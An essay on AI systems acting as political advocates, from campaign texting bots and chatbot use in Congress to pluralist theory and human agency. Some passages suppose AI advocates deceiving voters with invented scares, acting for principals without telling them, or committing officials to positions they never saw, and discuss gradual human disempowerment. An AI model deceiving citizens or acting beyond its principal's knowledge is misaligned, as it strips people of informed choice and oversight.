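# Competing AI systems that lobby for different interests in democratic politics

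## AI systems as political advocates

Political advocacy means trying to influence public decisions. Some people do it themselves, by writing to a legislator or knocking on doors for a candidate. Many leave it to a trade association, charity, union or hired lobbyist. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, software has taken on a growing share of this work. It can read a bill, write a letter about it and answer the reply.

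An AI advocate is an AI system that argues, lobbies or campaigns on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal, with varying degrees of human supervision. Suppose a state legislature is debating a bill that would require building owners to replace worn-out gas stoves and boilers with electric ones. The gas utility opposes the bill because it loses a customer whenever a home goes all-electric. A health charity supports it because gas stoves give off nitrogen dioxide, which irritates the lungs. A tenant with asthma would welcome losing the stove but suspects that the landlord will add the cost to the rent. If the utility sets up a chatbot to write to legislators against the bill, the utility is the principal and the chatbot is its AI advocate. The charity and the tenant can each set up an AI advocate of their own to lobby on the same bill.

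Inside lobbying is direct contact with officials, as when the utility's lobbyist meets the chair of the energy committee and hands over an amendment that exempts rented flats. Outside lobbying goes through the public, as when the charity asks its supporters to ring their representatives in the week before the vote. Campaigning aims to influence elections. The tenant, for example, might text neighbours in support of a candidate who has promised help with the rent. In the United States, the public can see much less of outside lobbying than of inside lobbying. Federal lobbying revenue passed $5 billion in the first year of Donald Trump's second term, according to Bloomberg Law's *Social Media ‘Unlobbyists’ Sway Powerful But Dodge Disclosure* (2026), but that total leaves out most paid grassroots mobilisation, public relations and polling, which disclosure law largely exempts.

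AI companies also lobby over the laws that will govern them, which is a separate subject from AI systems that act as lobbyists. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, counted more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists as working on AI issues. Washington lobbyists took in almost $130 million for such work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). The industry has put money into elections too. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) describes a $125 million fund at one political committee, Leading the Future, much of it from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In all these cases people are lobbying about AI, whereas an AI advocate can lobby on any issue, including stoves and rents. The two subjects overlap in one respect, because some of the same companies supply the models that AI advocates run on, including any advocates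 that argue for stricter AI laws.

### How much the principal hands over

A principal can hand over a little of the work or nearly all of it, and three degrees of delegation are worth keeping apart.

In the most limited form of AI advocacy, a person uses AI to draft a message. For example, a tenant asks a chatbot for a letter to a state senator, corrects a sentence about the lease and sends it. The tenant decides whom to contact, when to do so and what the final letter says.

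An AI system with more autonomy can run a campaign under instructions. A charity, for example, might supply its position papers and a list of phone numbers, and the system would then hold thousands of text conversations without an employee reading its messages before they go out. Convos, an American start-up, sells roughly this service. A campaign or nonprofit gives the company its biographies, policies and event details, and an AI agent trained on that material texts people and answers their questions, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*.

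A standing agent acts with the least human direction. A utility might leave one running with a general brief, such as protecting its gas business, and let it decide when and how to act. The agent might find a bill on gas stoves in committee, work out which members are wavering, and write to them before anyone at the utility has heard of the bill. Some researchers would also give citizens standing agents as personal political proxies.

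When an AI system drafts messages, a person approves each one. When it runs a campaign under instructions, a person approves the material and the audience. When it works as a standing agent, its principal approves little more than the brief, and may have to read what the agent did to learn how it applied the brief.

Real products can be hard to place on this scale. Subtext, a texting company, advertises IONCandidate, a bot that answers voters in a candidate's voice, as "requiring no staff training or manual oversight". Mitchell (2026), in *aKillion & Subtext launch AI texting tool for campaigns*, reported that the same product routes sensitive or complex exchanges to human staff. Both descriptions can be true, but only if the software decides which exchanges to route, in which case staff may never see a sensitive exchange that it misclassified as routine.

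### What lobbyists do besides persuade

Persuasion is the visible part of lobbying, but lobbyists also monitor bills, so that the utility learns of the stove measure before the hearing. They draft text, supply information to legislators who have few staff, and build coalitions, perhaps of restaurant owners and boiler fitters alongside the utility. AI has advanced much further on some of these tasks than on others.

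Monitoring is probably the most developed use of AI in political advocacy. In May 2026, the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that works on modernising Congress, warned congressional offices in its newsletter Keeping Pace that lobbyists and advocacy groups were already using AI agents to track legislation, watch policy and contact constituents. The newsletter gave no figures, so it is evidence that the practice exists but not of how common it is.

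In 2023, Nay at Stanford proposed and tested an early form of AI lobbying in *Large Language Models as Lobbyists*. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 judged whether a congressional bill was relevant to a given company and was right in 75.1 per cent of 485 cases. Answering "no" every time would have been right in 70.9 per cent. The model also wrote letters to the sponsors of the bills it judged relevant. In the example letter Nay published, a drug maker endorses federal bargaining over drug prices, which is unlikely to have been the company's view.

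Lobbyists seem to have become less reluctant to use AI to draft legislation. *Lobbyists Flirt with AI While Remaining Cautious of its Promises*, a Bloomberg Government article from the early years of chatbots, reports that several lobbyists said they would resist using AI for proposed legislative text, though junior staff at one firm already used it to monitor and transcribe hearings. Gongwer, a statehouse news service, now tells advocates that AI can cut the time needed for a first draft of testimony or an amendment from hours to minutes, while a human advocate shapes the argument and approves every word. Gongwer's advice doesn't show how many advocates follow it. A survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, whose members mostly run campaigns, provides slightly firmer evidence of AI use. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025)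 reports that a majority of members' firms used AI regularly and that more than 40 per cent expected it to transform the profession.

Legislators can now use chatbots to get information without a lobbyist. *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that Representative Mike Flood of Nebraska, while working on a housing bill, asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying up family homes. It also reports that Senator Tommy Tuberville of Alabama talks to ChatGPT about Medicare on long drives and compares it to talking to an expert. A legislator who is unsure about the stove bill might well ask a chatbot about indoor air before the charity's expert gets an appointment.

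Coalition building has changed least. Software can compare bills, find legislators who often sponsor measures together, and scan speeches and press releases for likely allies and opponents, according to GovBuddy (2026), a vendor in the field. This produces a list of people to approach. But for the boiler fitters and the utility to form a coalition, they must settle what each side gives up, and there is little sign yet that anyone leaves that bargaining to a machine. A standing agent that finds a bill, picks a strategy and recruits allies without a specific instruction is also still hypothetical, though software can already do many of the separate steps.

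### Texting voters in the 2026 midterms

At a conference of the civic-technology group mySociety (2024), Ben Worthy of Birkbeck College in London distinguished AI that lets groups do the same things better from AI that lets them do new things. Faster drafting improves an existing task, while holding tens of thousands of private conversations with voters, as American campaigns did before the November 2026 midterm congressional elections, is closer to something new.

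In *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a report for the US broadcaster NPR, Javaid (2026) described how the conversations work. The voter gets a short message that ends in a question. If the voter answers, a bot trained to sound like the candidate replies, within 30 seconds and in any language according to the chief executive of Convos. The bot also collects what voters say about their concerns, which the campaign can use to shape later messages. Accounts differ on who sends the first text. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told Javaid that a human writes and sends it in almost all cases, whereas Campaigns & Elections reported that the Convos agent sends it.

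Marty Santalucia, a partner at the texting firm Vector Political, told Javaid that the firm had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations in roughly the first half of 2026. About 5 to 10 per cent of people reply to such texts, and 10 to 20 per cent of those who reply continue for ten texts or more, so between one in 200 and one in 50 recipients has a conversation that long. A few continue for hours. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and by July 2026 had reached roughly half of its target of more than 100.

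By the end of October, even a candidate who disliked AI was using it to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House in West Virginia, who calls himself "personally pretty against AI" and has drafted a proposal to block data centres that local people do not want. Parsi said that using chatbots was probably his campaign's most complicated decision. He wanted people to feel that someone was listening to them.

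Republicans had moved faster than Democrats to use AI in campaigns. Their strategists were already using it to simulate how voters would react to events such as the Iran war, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), and in April one operative said that AI agents that would persuade voters by phone were still to come. One candidate, Peter Dixon, had already tried AI phone calls to voters in 2024, according to Dawn's *AI bot 'Jennifer' calling California voters for Congress hopeful*. Among Democrats, Zohran Mamdani used chatbots to organise volunteers in the race for mayor of New York, according to Deseret News (2026).

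The number of campaigns that took part is unknown. The vendors told Javaid that their clients prefer not to go public, partly to protect their methods and partly because they do not know how voters will react. The figures above also come from companies that sell the service, and they measure replies rather than changes in opinions or votes. Some competitors in the texting business reject the technology. Josh Justice, who runs the texting platform Peerly, thinks it is unethical to use generative AI to talk to voters and says a disclaimer would only partly help. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which works for progressive groups, worries that people will get a bot to say something horrific in the candidate's voice.

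### Chatbots on the receiving end

The officials advocates lobby use the same tools. In the summer of 2026, the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida filed an amendment to the annual defence bill with a summary that still contained a time stamp and the words "Claude responded", a reference to Anthropic's chatbot. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that the aide had broken no House rule. Another aide uses Microsoft's Copilot to write amendments to spending bills, and that aide's subcommittee has used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and questions to ask them.

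Both chambers of Congress let staff use AI chatbots for their work. The Senate memo published in 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot* says Copilot can help with tasks including drafting, talking points, briefing material and research. The House bought 6,000 Copilot licences, and staff now use about half of them. Its guidance lets staff use AI to help write a bill but not to finalise one, and forbids them to give a chatbot constituents' personal information. A manager must approve AI-written letters to constituents, according to The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*. But most of the staff who spoke to The Washington Post, whose reporting the Inquirer republished, did not know the rules, and nobody the Post asked could name a colleague disciplined for breaking them. Copilot refuses to write attacks on a party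 or politician, but this does not affect whose interests an amendment serves.

The executive branch is also moving toward drafting with AI. Representative Ted Lieu of California had ChatGPT write a resolution in 2023, when this was still a novelty. McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws* later reported that the Trump administration was planning to draft transport regulations with Google's Gemini. AI has also helped generate large numbers of the public comments that agencies have to read on energy projects and environmental rules, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). One disputed case was a campaign over air-quality rules in Southern California.

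Advocates can use AI agents, but as of May 2026 no parliament, including the US Congress, had formally approved them for internal use, according to *Keeping Pace*. This gives advocates an advantage over the offices they write to. A utility, for example, can have an agent work on a bill about stoves day and night, while a legislator's aide has only a chatbot to help with the inbox.

Several AI systems could be involved before anyone votes on the bill. The utility's system drafts an amendment, and an aide asks a chatbot to summarise it. The charity's bot texts voters about it. The tenant sends a letter written by one chatbot and sorted by another. The utility, the charity and the tenant each have an AI advocate with rivals ready to contradict it, which seems like ordinary democratic politics on a larger scale. Does that rivalry protect or weaken human agency, meaning people's ability to form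 political views for reasons, to give and revise instructions, and to decide?

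## Human agency in politics and how it can be lost

What people need to keep their agency depends on their role. As a principal, the tenant has to control the chatbot's instructions. The tenant is also a citizen whom the charity's bot is trying to persuade, and in that role has to form views based on reasons. The senator who votes on the stove bill has to be able to decide. Each kind of agency has to be explained separately, because the tenant could keep control of the chatbot and still believe a lie in a text message.

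### The principal

The principal's problem arose with elected representatives long before it arose with chatbots. Some theorists see the representative as a delegate who follows constituents' preferences, and others as a trustee who follows their own judgement. In a 1967 book, the political theorist Hanna Pitkin defined representing as making present again. In politics, that means making citizens' voices and opinions present in policy-making, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*. According to the same entry, Pitkin declined to choose between delegate and trustee, and advised citizens to safeguard the autonomy of both the representative and the people represented. In a chapter that the journal *Raisons politiques* reprinted as *Political Representation*, Pitkin describes representation as acting in people's interest while responding to their wishes.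 A representative should therefore be neither an independent expert nor someone who merely carries out orders.

Suppose the tenant tells an AI advocate to get rid of the stove, and a committee then amends the bill to let landlords recover the cost through the rent. An advocate that only follows orders will keep supporting the bill. One that acts as an independent expert might decide that the rent matters more and start opposing the bill. Pitkin's standard rules out both and would require the advocate to tell the tenant about the amendment and take new instructions.

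A principal's agency therefore requires knowing roughly what the advocate is doing, understanding it well enough to object, and being able to redirect or stop it before the vote. A principal could lose that agency without any dramatic event. For example, a standing agent might work for years from a one-line brief, making trade-offs that the tenant never hears about. Researchers have begun to test whether AI representatives are faithful to the people they speak for, but even a faithful one could fail to tell its principal what it is doing. In an organisation, some people can lose agency while others keep it. If the charity's director settles its position on rents with an AI system and never asks the members, only the director still has agency as a principal.

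### The citizen

People can be persuaded without losing their agency. If the charity's bot gives the tenant accurate information about nitrogen dioxide and the tenant changes their mind, they have formed a view for a reason. Citizens need access to the relevant reasons, including the other side's, and some chance to weigh them without anyone secretly steering the choice.

The philosopher Philip Pettit explains in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* why hidden power over a choice matters even when nobody uses it. He holds that people are free when nobody dominates them, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere with their choices at will. Someone can interfere by removing an option, penalizing it or misrepresenting it, which includes deception and manipulation. A slave with a kindly master may do as they please, but they are still unfree because they can do so only while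 the master lets them.

If the tenant learns about the stove bill only through one company's assistant, that company is a doorkeeper. It might never slant an answer, but the tenant would be relying on its goodwill. Pettit says such domination comes in degrees, which depend partly on how difficult or dangerous it would be to interfere. Without degrees the idea would be useless, because almost anyone who reads a newspaper or uses a phone would seem to be dominated. A company that would face prosecution for slanting answers, or whose users could easily leave, has less of this power than a monopoly that nobody inspects.

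### The official

To have agency, an official must weigh the considerations for and against a decision, be free to decide either way, and be able to explain the result. American administrative law has a similar rule. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an order by the Secretary of Agriculture fixing certain livestock-market rates would be invalid if an assistant, rather than the Secretary, had considered the evidence and arguments. Assistants may still sift and analyse evidence, but the person who decides must appraise it, according to LexPlug's summary of the case.

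The rule covers proceedings that resemble a trial, so it does not bind a senator deciding how to vote, but its distinction between getting help with the reading and handing over the judgement is still useful. A senator who asks a chatbot to summarise 300 pages of testimony on stoves, then argues with an aide about the exemption for rented flats, is still exercising judgement. The senator has handed that judgement over if they vote whichever way the summary leans and could not say why the exemption is there.

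### Losing a vote without losing agency

None of this guarantees that people get what they want. Pettit takes up Isaiah Berlin's argument that if freedom meant only that nothing blocks your preferences, a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. In politics, the tenant could lose after studying the bill, instructing an advocate and voting, and still have exercised agency. The tenant could also win without playing any part, because the utility's lobbyist missed a deadline.

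Pettit proposes a "tough-luck test", under which people should have reason to regard an unwelcome law as bad luck, and not as the work of a will hostile or indifferent to their interests. That requires an equal share in controlling lawmakers, through elections, the right to challenge decisions, and limits on what governments may do. The test explains why outcomes alone are poor evidence about agency. A utility company may get the same statute by winning an open argument or by being the only one heard.

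### Three hard cases

An AI proxy might lobby on every bill exactly as a tenant would, but never tell the tenant. The best argument for such a proxy starts from how little most people now say to their representatives. Neblo (2025), in *The Future of Constituent Engagement*, told Congress that only one in seven eligible voters had contacted their representative in the past year, and that for most of the others silence was a sign of frustration. The proxy would put the tenant's view on record every time, without taking up any of the tenant's time. Union members already let their officers lobby for them without reading every submission.

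But the tenant may have no view for the proxy to copy. People who are torn between cleaner air and lower rent make up their minds by reading about the bill, talking to neighbours and working out which loss they could accept. A proxy that writes to the senator before then skips this process. Only the tenant could confirm that the letters match the tenant's views, and the tenant doesn't know they exist. So the tenant has lost agency, even if every letter serves the tenant's interests. Most of that agency would be easy to restore. A tenant who chose not to be told about each letter, can read a log at any time and can switch the proxy off is in much the same position as the union members, who can ask to see a submission and vote their officers out.

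Suppose a town has 10,000 residents, 5,200 of whom support the stove bill. The utility's bot frightens 1,000 supporters into opposing it with a false story about power cuts, and the charity's bot shames 1,000 opponents into supporting it. One could argue that this did no harm. Support is still 5,200, so neither side has gained control of public opinion and legislators see the same poll results as before. The town is also better off than it would be with only one bot, and people rarely weigh reasons carefully in ordinary campaigns either.

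But 2,000 residents now hold a view that they did not reach by weighing reasons. The total counts their opinions accurately, but it is a misleading record of what people think when they have a fair chance to think. Suppose instead that both bots lobbied every resident and each resident ended up with the opinion they started with. Those opinions would still depend on both bots continuing, and the utility could shift them if the charity ran out of money. The rivalry protects the poll result but doesn't protect the residents' agency. It would have supported their agency if the charity's bot had exposed the story about power cuts, because residents would then have had a reason to weigh. Experiments on AI persuasion often report average shifts in opinion, and an average of zero could hide these differences.

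In the last case, citizens' AI systems write to a senator, the senator's AI system answers, and no human reads the messages. Congressional offices already use AI to sort constituent mail, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Defenders of this kind of correspondence can point out that members of Congress were not reading most of the letters anyway. In The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*, a former member recalls that constituents' emails and calls usually appeared as a tally in the briefing memo before a vote. A senator could learn much more from software that read every letter, for example that most of a bill's supporters are tenants who fear a rent increase.

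Critics can reply that a letter used to show that somebody cared enough to write it. McCabe writes in *Arguing with the Machine* that representatives could respect the effort even when they disagreed with the constituent, whereas a chatbot can now produce a polished 2,500-word rebuttal in seconds. Officials have had trouble telling human messages from AI ones for years. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* describes an experiment with over 7,000 state legislators in which response rates to emails written by people and by GPT-3, an early model, differed by just 2 per cent.

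The critics are right that if no human reads anything, the senator and the citizens learn nothing about each other. But that loss comes from removing people at both ends, which automation doesn't have to do. If the tenant chose what to ask for and the senator studies a fair summary before voting, the exchange works like a detailed opinion poll, and both keep some agency. If the senator's system also promises support for an amendment the senator has never seen, the senator has lost that agency.

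### What agents could do to democratic institutions

These cases involve a few people and one bill, but AI agents could affect whole institutions. In the essay *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* (September 2025), Lazar and Cuéllar argue that agents able to do almost any digital task would worsen democracies' existing problems. Such agents could put office workers out of work and feed populist anger, give a few firms more leverage over the state, and fill public debate with so much machine-made material that real people leave. Lazar and Cuéllar also see newer dangers. An AI companion could win someone's trust and then use it to change their politics. A bureaucracy of obedient software would remove the officials who now slow down or refuse a leader's improper orders.

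The same essay describes how agents could serve as "cognitive prosthetics" that guide people through complicated choices, as shields that detect manipulation, and as advocates that help people act together against companies or governments. The tenant might use one agent to understand the bill, another to check the utility's texts and a third to find other tenants in the building. Lazar and Cuéllar think much depends on whether democratic states support open and decentralised access to the best models.

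Lazar and Cuéllar also hold that people cannot outsource setting the agenda, forming a common will or making the final choice without undermining what makes these activities worthwhile. Citizens who argue with one another may come to take other people's interests into account, and a silent proxy that calculates where their existing preferences overlap would miss this. People on the losing side also need to see how a decision was made if they are to accept it, which is difficult when an opaque model made it. The limit on outsourcing is hard to apply, however. An agent that picks five bills out of 500 for the tenant to look at has already set part of the tenant's agenda, though most people would call it a filter.

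*Rules Before Oracles* (2026) also treats procedure as part of what collective agency is, but is more hopeful about automation. Self-government has always taken time, and citizens in ancient Athens had that time partly because enslaved people did the work. Machines could free people's time without enslaving anyone, as long as citizens can still understand the procedures they use. That would help tenants who have no free evening to attend a hearing. This argument assumes that people who lose their work to machines would still have an income and would want to spend their free time on politics.

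### Why governments listen

Free time and a loyal advocate would help people less if governments had less reason to listen to them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could bring this about without any sudden seizure of power. People influence a state visibly by voting, but states also depend on them for taxes, labour, military service and willing compliance with the law, so governments have to treat them tolerably well. Even a dictatorship needs human police officers, who can refuse orders.

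AI could weaken each of these forms of dependence. If machines produced most of the wealth, the state could live on taxes from AI profits. If they did the work of clerks and soldiers, fewer people would be able to refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so needs its citizens less. They call the milder outcome relative disempowerment. Elections continue and services may even improve, but politicians rely on AI systems to tell them what to enact, and the public has less and less influence over them. Every interest could then have a tireless, honest AI advocate and still get little from a government that no longer needed the people that advocate represented.

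The historical evidence only partly supports the comparison with oil states. Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014), in *The Political Resource Curse*, studied 166 countries from 1816 to 2006. They found that greater dependence on natural resources made autocracies less likely to become democracies, but had no appreciable effect on whether existing democracies survived. Norway and Canada, for instance, had strong institutions before they found large amounts of oil. On this evidence, a democracy that can already hold its leaders to account might also withstand large AI revenues.

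Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, found that countries with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980, but that after 1980 those without it did so at more than twice the rate of the producers. They trace the change to the 1970s, when governments took control of oil income that foreign companies had kept. This fits the mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues propose and suggests that AI's effect on democracy will depend heavily on whether AI profits go to the state or stay with companies.

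The oil evidence is a good reason to doubt that established democracies would collapse. It is weaker evidence about relative disempowerment, because Wiens and colleagues classed each country as either a democracy or an autocracy, and a democracy whose elections mattered less would still count as a democracy. Oil also never replaced the clerks and soldiers who work for the state.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback loops Kulveit and colleagues describe all make matters worse and leave out the people who would fight back. Disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers who demanded limits on AI in 2023. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt but expect that AI-assisted surveillance and policing could stop it early. Jedlička is probably right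 that people would not give up influence quietly. But a strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so this kind of resistance is most likely to succeed before machines can do their jobs.

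## The argument that rival advocates protect the public

The utility, the charity and the tenant are each trying to win, not to protect the public. Adversarial pluralism is the view that their competition still protects the public better than any neutral authority would. American writers developed this view between the 1780s and the 1950s, and some of their reasons for it apply to software much better than others.

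### Madison on faction

James Madison wrote *The Federalist 10* (1787) to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. He defined a faction as a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, who share a passion or interest that conflicts with other people's rights or the community's lasting interests. He argued that a government could get rid of factions only by abolishing liberty or by giving everyone the same opinions, so he wanted to limit the harm they could do.

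Madison worried less about minority factions, because the majority could vote them down. His remedy for an unjust majority was a large republic. A large country contains more interests, so a majority is less likely to want the same unjust thing. If a majority does want it, its members will struggle to learn how many they are and to act together.

That last point depends on communication being difficult, and AI makes it easier. An agent that could find every tenant with asthma in an afternoon could also find every member of a majority that wanted to strip some group of its rights. Madison's confidence that a majority can outvote a minority faction also looks doubtful, because a majority can defeat the utility's amendment exempting rented flats only if it hears about it.

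James Madison wrote in *The Federalist 51* (1788) that "opposite and rival interests" can make up for the lack of better motives, and this became later pluralists' favorite phrase from the essay. He was mainly describing the branches of government, and he thought each branch needed both a motive to resist the others and the constitutional power to do so, such as the president's power to veto a bill. The tenant has a motive to resist the utility but no comparable power.

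Madison then applied the idea to society. A country could protect its minorities with an authority independent of the people, such as a hereditary ruler, but that authority might side with an unjust majority or turn on everyone. He preferred to rely on having many interests, and compared this to religious freedom, which is safest where there are many sects.

### Truman, Dahl and Galbraith

Madison treated factions as a danger to be contained. Twentieth-century pluralists were more inclined to see interest groups as a normal part of politics, and even as a source of stability. In *The Governmental Process* (1951), the political scientist David Truman described interest groups as people with shared attitudes who make claims on other groups.

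Truman thought that overlapping memberships kept the groups moderate. A restaurant owner whose trade association opposes the stove bill may also have a child with asthma, and would then probably not want the association to go too far. According to *Neo-Pluralism* (Manley, 1983), a critical history of the school, Truman took this idea from an earlier theorist, Arthur Bentley. He also relied on potential groups, meaning people who share an interest and could organise if they needed to. Wikisum's *The governmental process*, a set of students' notes on his book, records his conclusion that interest groups are the "balance wheel" of American politics.

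An AI advocate for the restaurant trade represents only that interest. If a restaurant owner has mixed feelings because their child has asthma, those feelings affect what the advocate does only if the owner includes them in its instructions. AI advocacy could therefore remove some of the moderation that Truman counted on, even if every group had an advocate.

Robert Dahl, probably the most influential of the pluralists, based his case on elections. He called real democracies "polyarchies" because they fall short of full political equality and majority rule. *Polyarchy & Participation* (Krouse 1982) explains that Dahl thought elections and constant political competition increase the number and variety of minorities whose wishes leaders must consider. The result is rule by many minorities rather than by one, as in a dictatorship. Dahl wrote in 1956 that any active and legitimate group in the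 United States would very probably make itself heard effectively at some stage of a decision. He and his fellow pluralists admitted that power was unequal, but thought the inequalities did not accumulate, since people without money might have numbers or votes.

Dahl claimed that active groups get a hearing, but his early theory didn't need most people to take part. He feared that a surge of participation would bring in citizens with authoritarian attitudes and weaken support for democratic rules. Cheap AI advocates for everyone would cause that kind of surge. A supporter of AI advocacy can use Dahl's claim about active groups, but has to reject his early view that it is just as well if many people stay inactive.

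The economist John Kenneth Galbraith made a similar argument about markets in 1952, in a chapter reprinted in *The Essential Galbraith* (2001). Economists had relied on competition between sellers to protect buyers and workers. Galbraith thought that in industries with a few giant firms, the restraint came instead from the firms' customers and suppliers, including workers. He called this countervailing power. In the early 1920s, American steelworkers still worked twelve hours a day and seventy-two hours a week. The steel companies' power gave them a reason to form a union, which could then win a share of the companies' profits. Large retail chains put the same kind of pressure on manufacturers.

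Galbraith claimed that power tends to produce its own opposition, but he acknowledged exceptions. Small housebuilders, for example, never gained leverage over the firms that sold them materials. Countervailing power needs some capacity to organise, and it stops working during inflation, when sellers have plenty of other customers. He later admitted that he had carried the idea "somewhat to the extreme".

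His mechanism is weaker in politics than in the steel industry. A union can win higher wages for the workers who join it, but a tenant gets cleaner air whether or not they helped to pass the bill. Many tenants will therefore leave the work to others, for the reason Mancur Olson gave in the 1960s. AI advocates might help by making the work almost effortless.

### Who is missing, and what counts as protection

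E. E. Schattschneider's *The Semisovereign People* (1960) contains the best-known objection to pluralism, that in the pluralist heaven "the heavenly chorus sings with a strong upper-class accent". According to MDWiki's *Elmer Eric Schattschneider*, he found the range of organised groups amazingly narrow and biased towards business. He also found that people who take part in interest groups differ more from those who don't than voters do from non-voters.

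Schattschneider also thought that the outcome of a political fight often depends on who joins it. The losing side tries to bring in bystanders, while the winning side tries to keep the matter private. *E. E. Schattschneider*, an essay on the book, credits him with making agenda-setting part of the study of policy, and describes the book as a defence of political parties against group theories. AI could bring more people into a fight or help keep them out. The charity's bot can tell thousands of voters about the stove bill in a day, but a standing agent working for the utility could get the amendment settled in committee before the charity learns of it.

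Pluralists could reply that Schattschneider had counted organised groups and left out potential ones. If a bill threatened tenants badly enough, they would organise, and a sensible legislator would anticipate this. The reply is hard to test, since almost any silent group might be a potential one. Ross studied how groups behaved when pluralism was most popular, in a dissertation on House committee hearings between 1945 and 1960. The data suggested a system in which groups rarely came or went, rather than one of constant competition and shifting alliances.

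Dahl moved a long way towards the critics. In 1976 he and Charles Lindblom wrote that business had a privileged position that ordinary interest groups lacked, and that governments respond more to the better-off. By 1982 Dahl was warning that systems of independent groups can entrench injustice, distort the public agenda, weaken civic feeling and take over functions that belong to the public. Manley, who favours a Marxist class analysis, takes these concessions as a sign that the theory had failed. But Dahl still thought that democracy was impossible without independent organisations, and his concessions do not show that he was wrong about this.

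Theodore Lowi had a different complaint, which would hold even if every interest were organised. In *The Public Philosophy*, Lowi (1967) attacked what he called interest-group liberalism. Its supporters assumed that countervailing power usually turns up, and that the government should help create it where it doesn't. He objected that the government was in effect handing public power to private groups. His most extreme example was the National Recovery Administration of the 1930s, under which industries helped write their own codes of competition.

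Lowi also accused the pluralists of quoting only half of Madison's definition of faction, as Galston (2007) recounts in *An old debate renewed*. They kept the idea of a group with a common interest but dropped the idea that this interest might harm the rest of the community. They did this on purpose. Dahl and Lindblom thought "the public interest" usually meant whatever policy the speaker liked. Some defenders of group theory added that it only described politics, and that Lowi was attacking an ideology they had never held.

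Galston accepts that the public interest is a disputed idea, but thinks it can still be used to rule out bad choices. He discusses the philosopher Wayne Leys, who proposed that the public interest consists mainly of equal concern for everyone's interests, fair procedures and an aversion to needless conflict. Without a standard like this, the pluralist argument becomes circular. *Interest Group Pluralism*, a set of university lecture notes, lists the theory's premises and concludes that the balance the groups reach defines the public interest. By that definition, rival advocates always protect the public, whatever happens to the tenant. Human agency is a better test, because people who disagree about stoves can still agree on whether the tenant could instruct an advocate, hear the other side and see a senator make a real decision.

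### Six premises

Schattschneider's objection is also the best reason to hope that AI advocates could help. If most people are left out of lobbying because they cannot afford it, cheap software could let them take part. The argument that this would protect people's agency can be set out as six premises.

1. Every affected interest has an advocate.
2. Rival pressures offset each other and do not simply reward the better equipped.
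3. Those who decide learn from hearing rivals.
4. Rivalry punishes falsehood.
5. Advocates are loyal to their principals and independent of their rivals.
6. Advocates speak for real people, and officials can take in what they say.

The lecture notes contain versions of several of these premises. They assume that leaders represent their members accurately, that every significant interest eventually organises, and that competition among groups leads to a compromise. They do not assume that anyone learns anything or that the groups tell the truth. An argument about agency has to add premises 3 and 4, because a compromise between two misled groups may be stable even if neither group would have accepted it knowing the facts.

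If premise 1 is false, the advocates who take part can make a deal at the expense of people who have no advocate. The charity might accept a clause that lets landlords recover the cost of new stoves through the rent, in return for an earlier deadline. The air would get cleaner, but the tenants would pay for the stoves and the landlords would lose nothing.

Premise 2 is about what happens once everyone has an advocate. If a thousand letters count for more than one good letter, or if a costly model argues much better than a free one, the utility can win just by spending more. In the 1980s, the economist Gary Becker developed a mathematical version of the idea that opposing pressures limit each other.

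If premise 3 is false, the senator could hear from both sides and still learn nothing. Suppose the utility puts the cost of replacing a stove at $6,000 and the charity puts it at $1,000. A senator who settles on $3,500 has learned something only if both sides exaggerated by about the same amount. Premise 4 is supposed to stop them from exaggerating, because a rival can expose a false figure and embarrass whoever used it. But if corrections don't undo the effect of a lie, the charity may do better by inventing a scare of its own than by correcting the utility's story about power cuts.

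Premise 5 rules out cases where the advocates only appear to be rivals. The tenant's advocate may run on a model from a company that has a large contract with the utility, and it might leave out the best argument for the bill without the tenant noticing. Premise 6 rules out cases where lawmakers can't tell what real people want. One principal could invent ten thousand tenants, and even if all of them were real, a state senator with two aides might be unable to find out what they wanted.

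The premises also affect one another. More advocates make premise 1 easier to satisfy and premise 6 harder, since each new advocate adds more messages. If each of the six premises had a 90 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six were true would be about 53 per cent. This calculation shows why a good case for one or two premises is not enough, although it is too harsh in one way, because each premise can be partly true and partial protection is worth having.

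Even if all six are true, they show only that rivalry protects people. To argue that rivalry protects people better than a neutral authority would, a pluralist must also show what is wrong with neutral authorities.

### Why politics is not a courtroom

Courts are the most familiar example of partisan argument that serves a public purpose. Each lawyer argues for one side, and the hope is that each will reveal what the other would rather hide. But lawyers in court must follow rules, most of which have no equivalent in politics.

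A judge has to hear both sides, generally may not discuss the case in private with one of them, and must step aside if they have a personal stake in it. A senator, by contrast, can refuse to see the tenant, have lunch with the utility's lobbyist and accept donations from its executives. The US Supreme Court held in 1984 that the constitutional right to petition the government does not oblige policymakers to listen. Federal agencies are more like judges, since they must respond to significant comments on the rules they propose.

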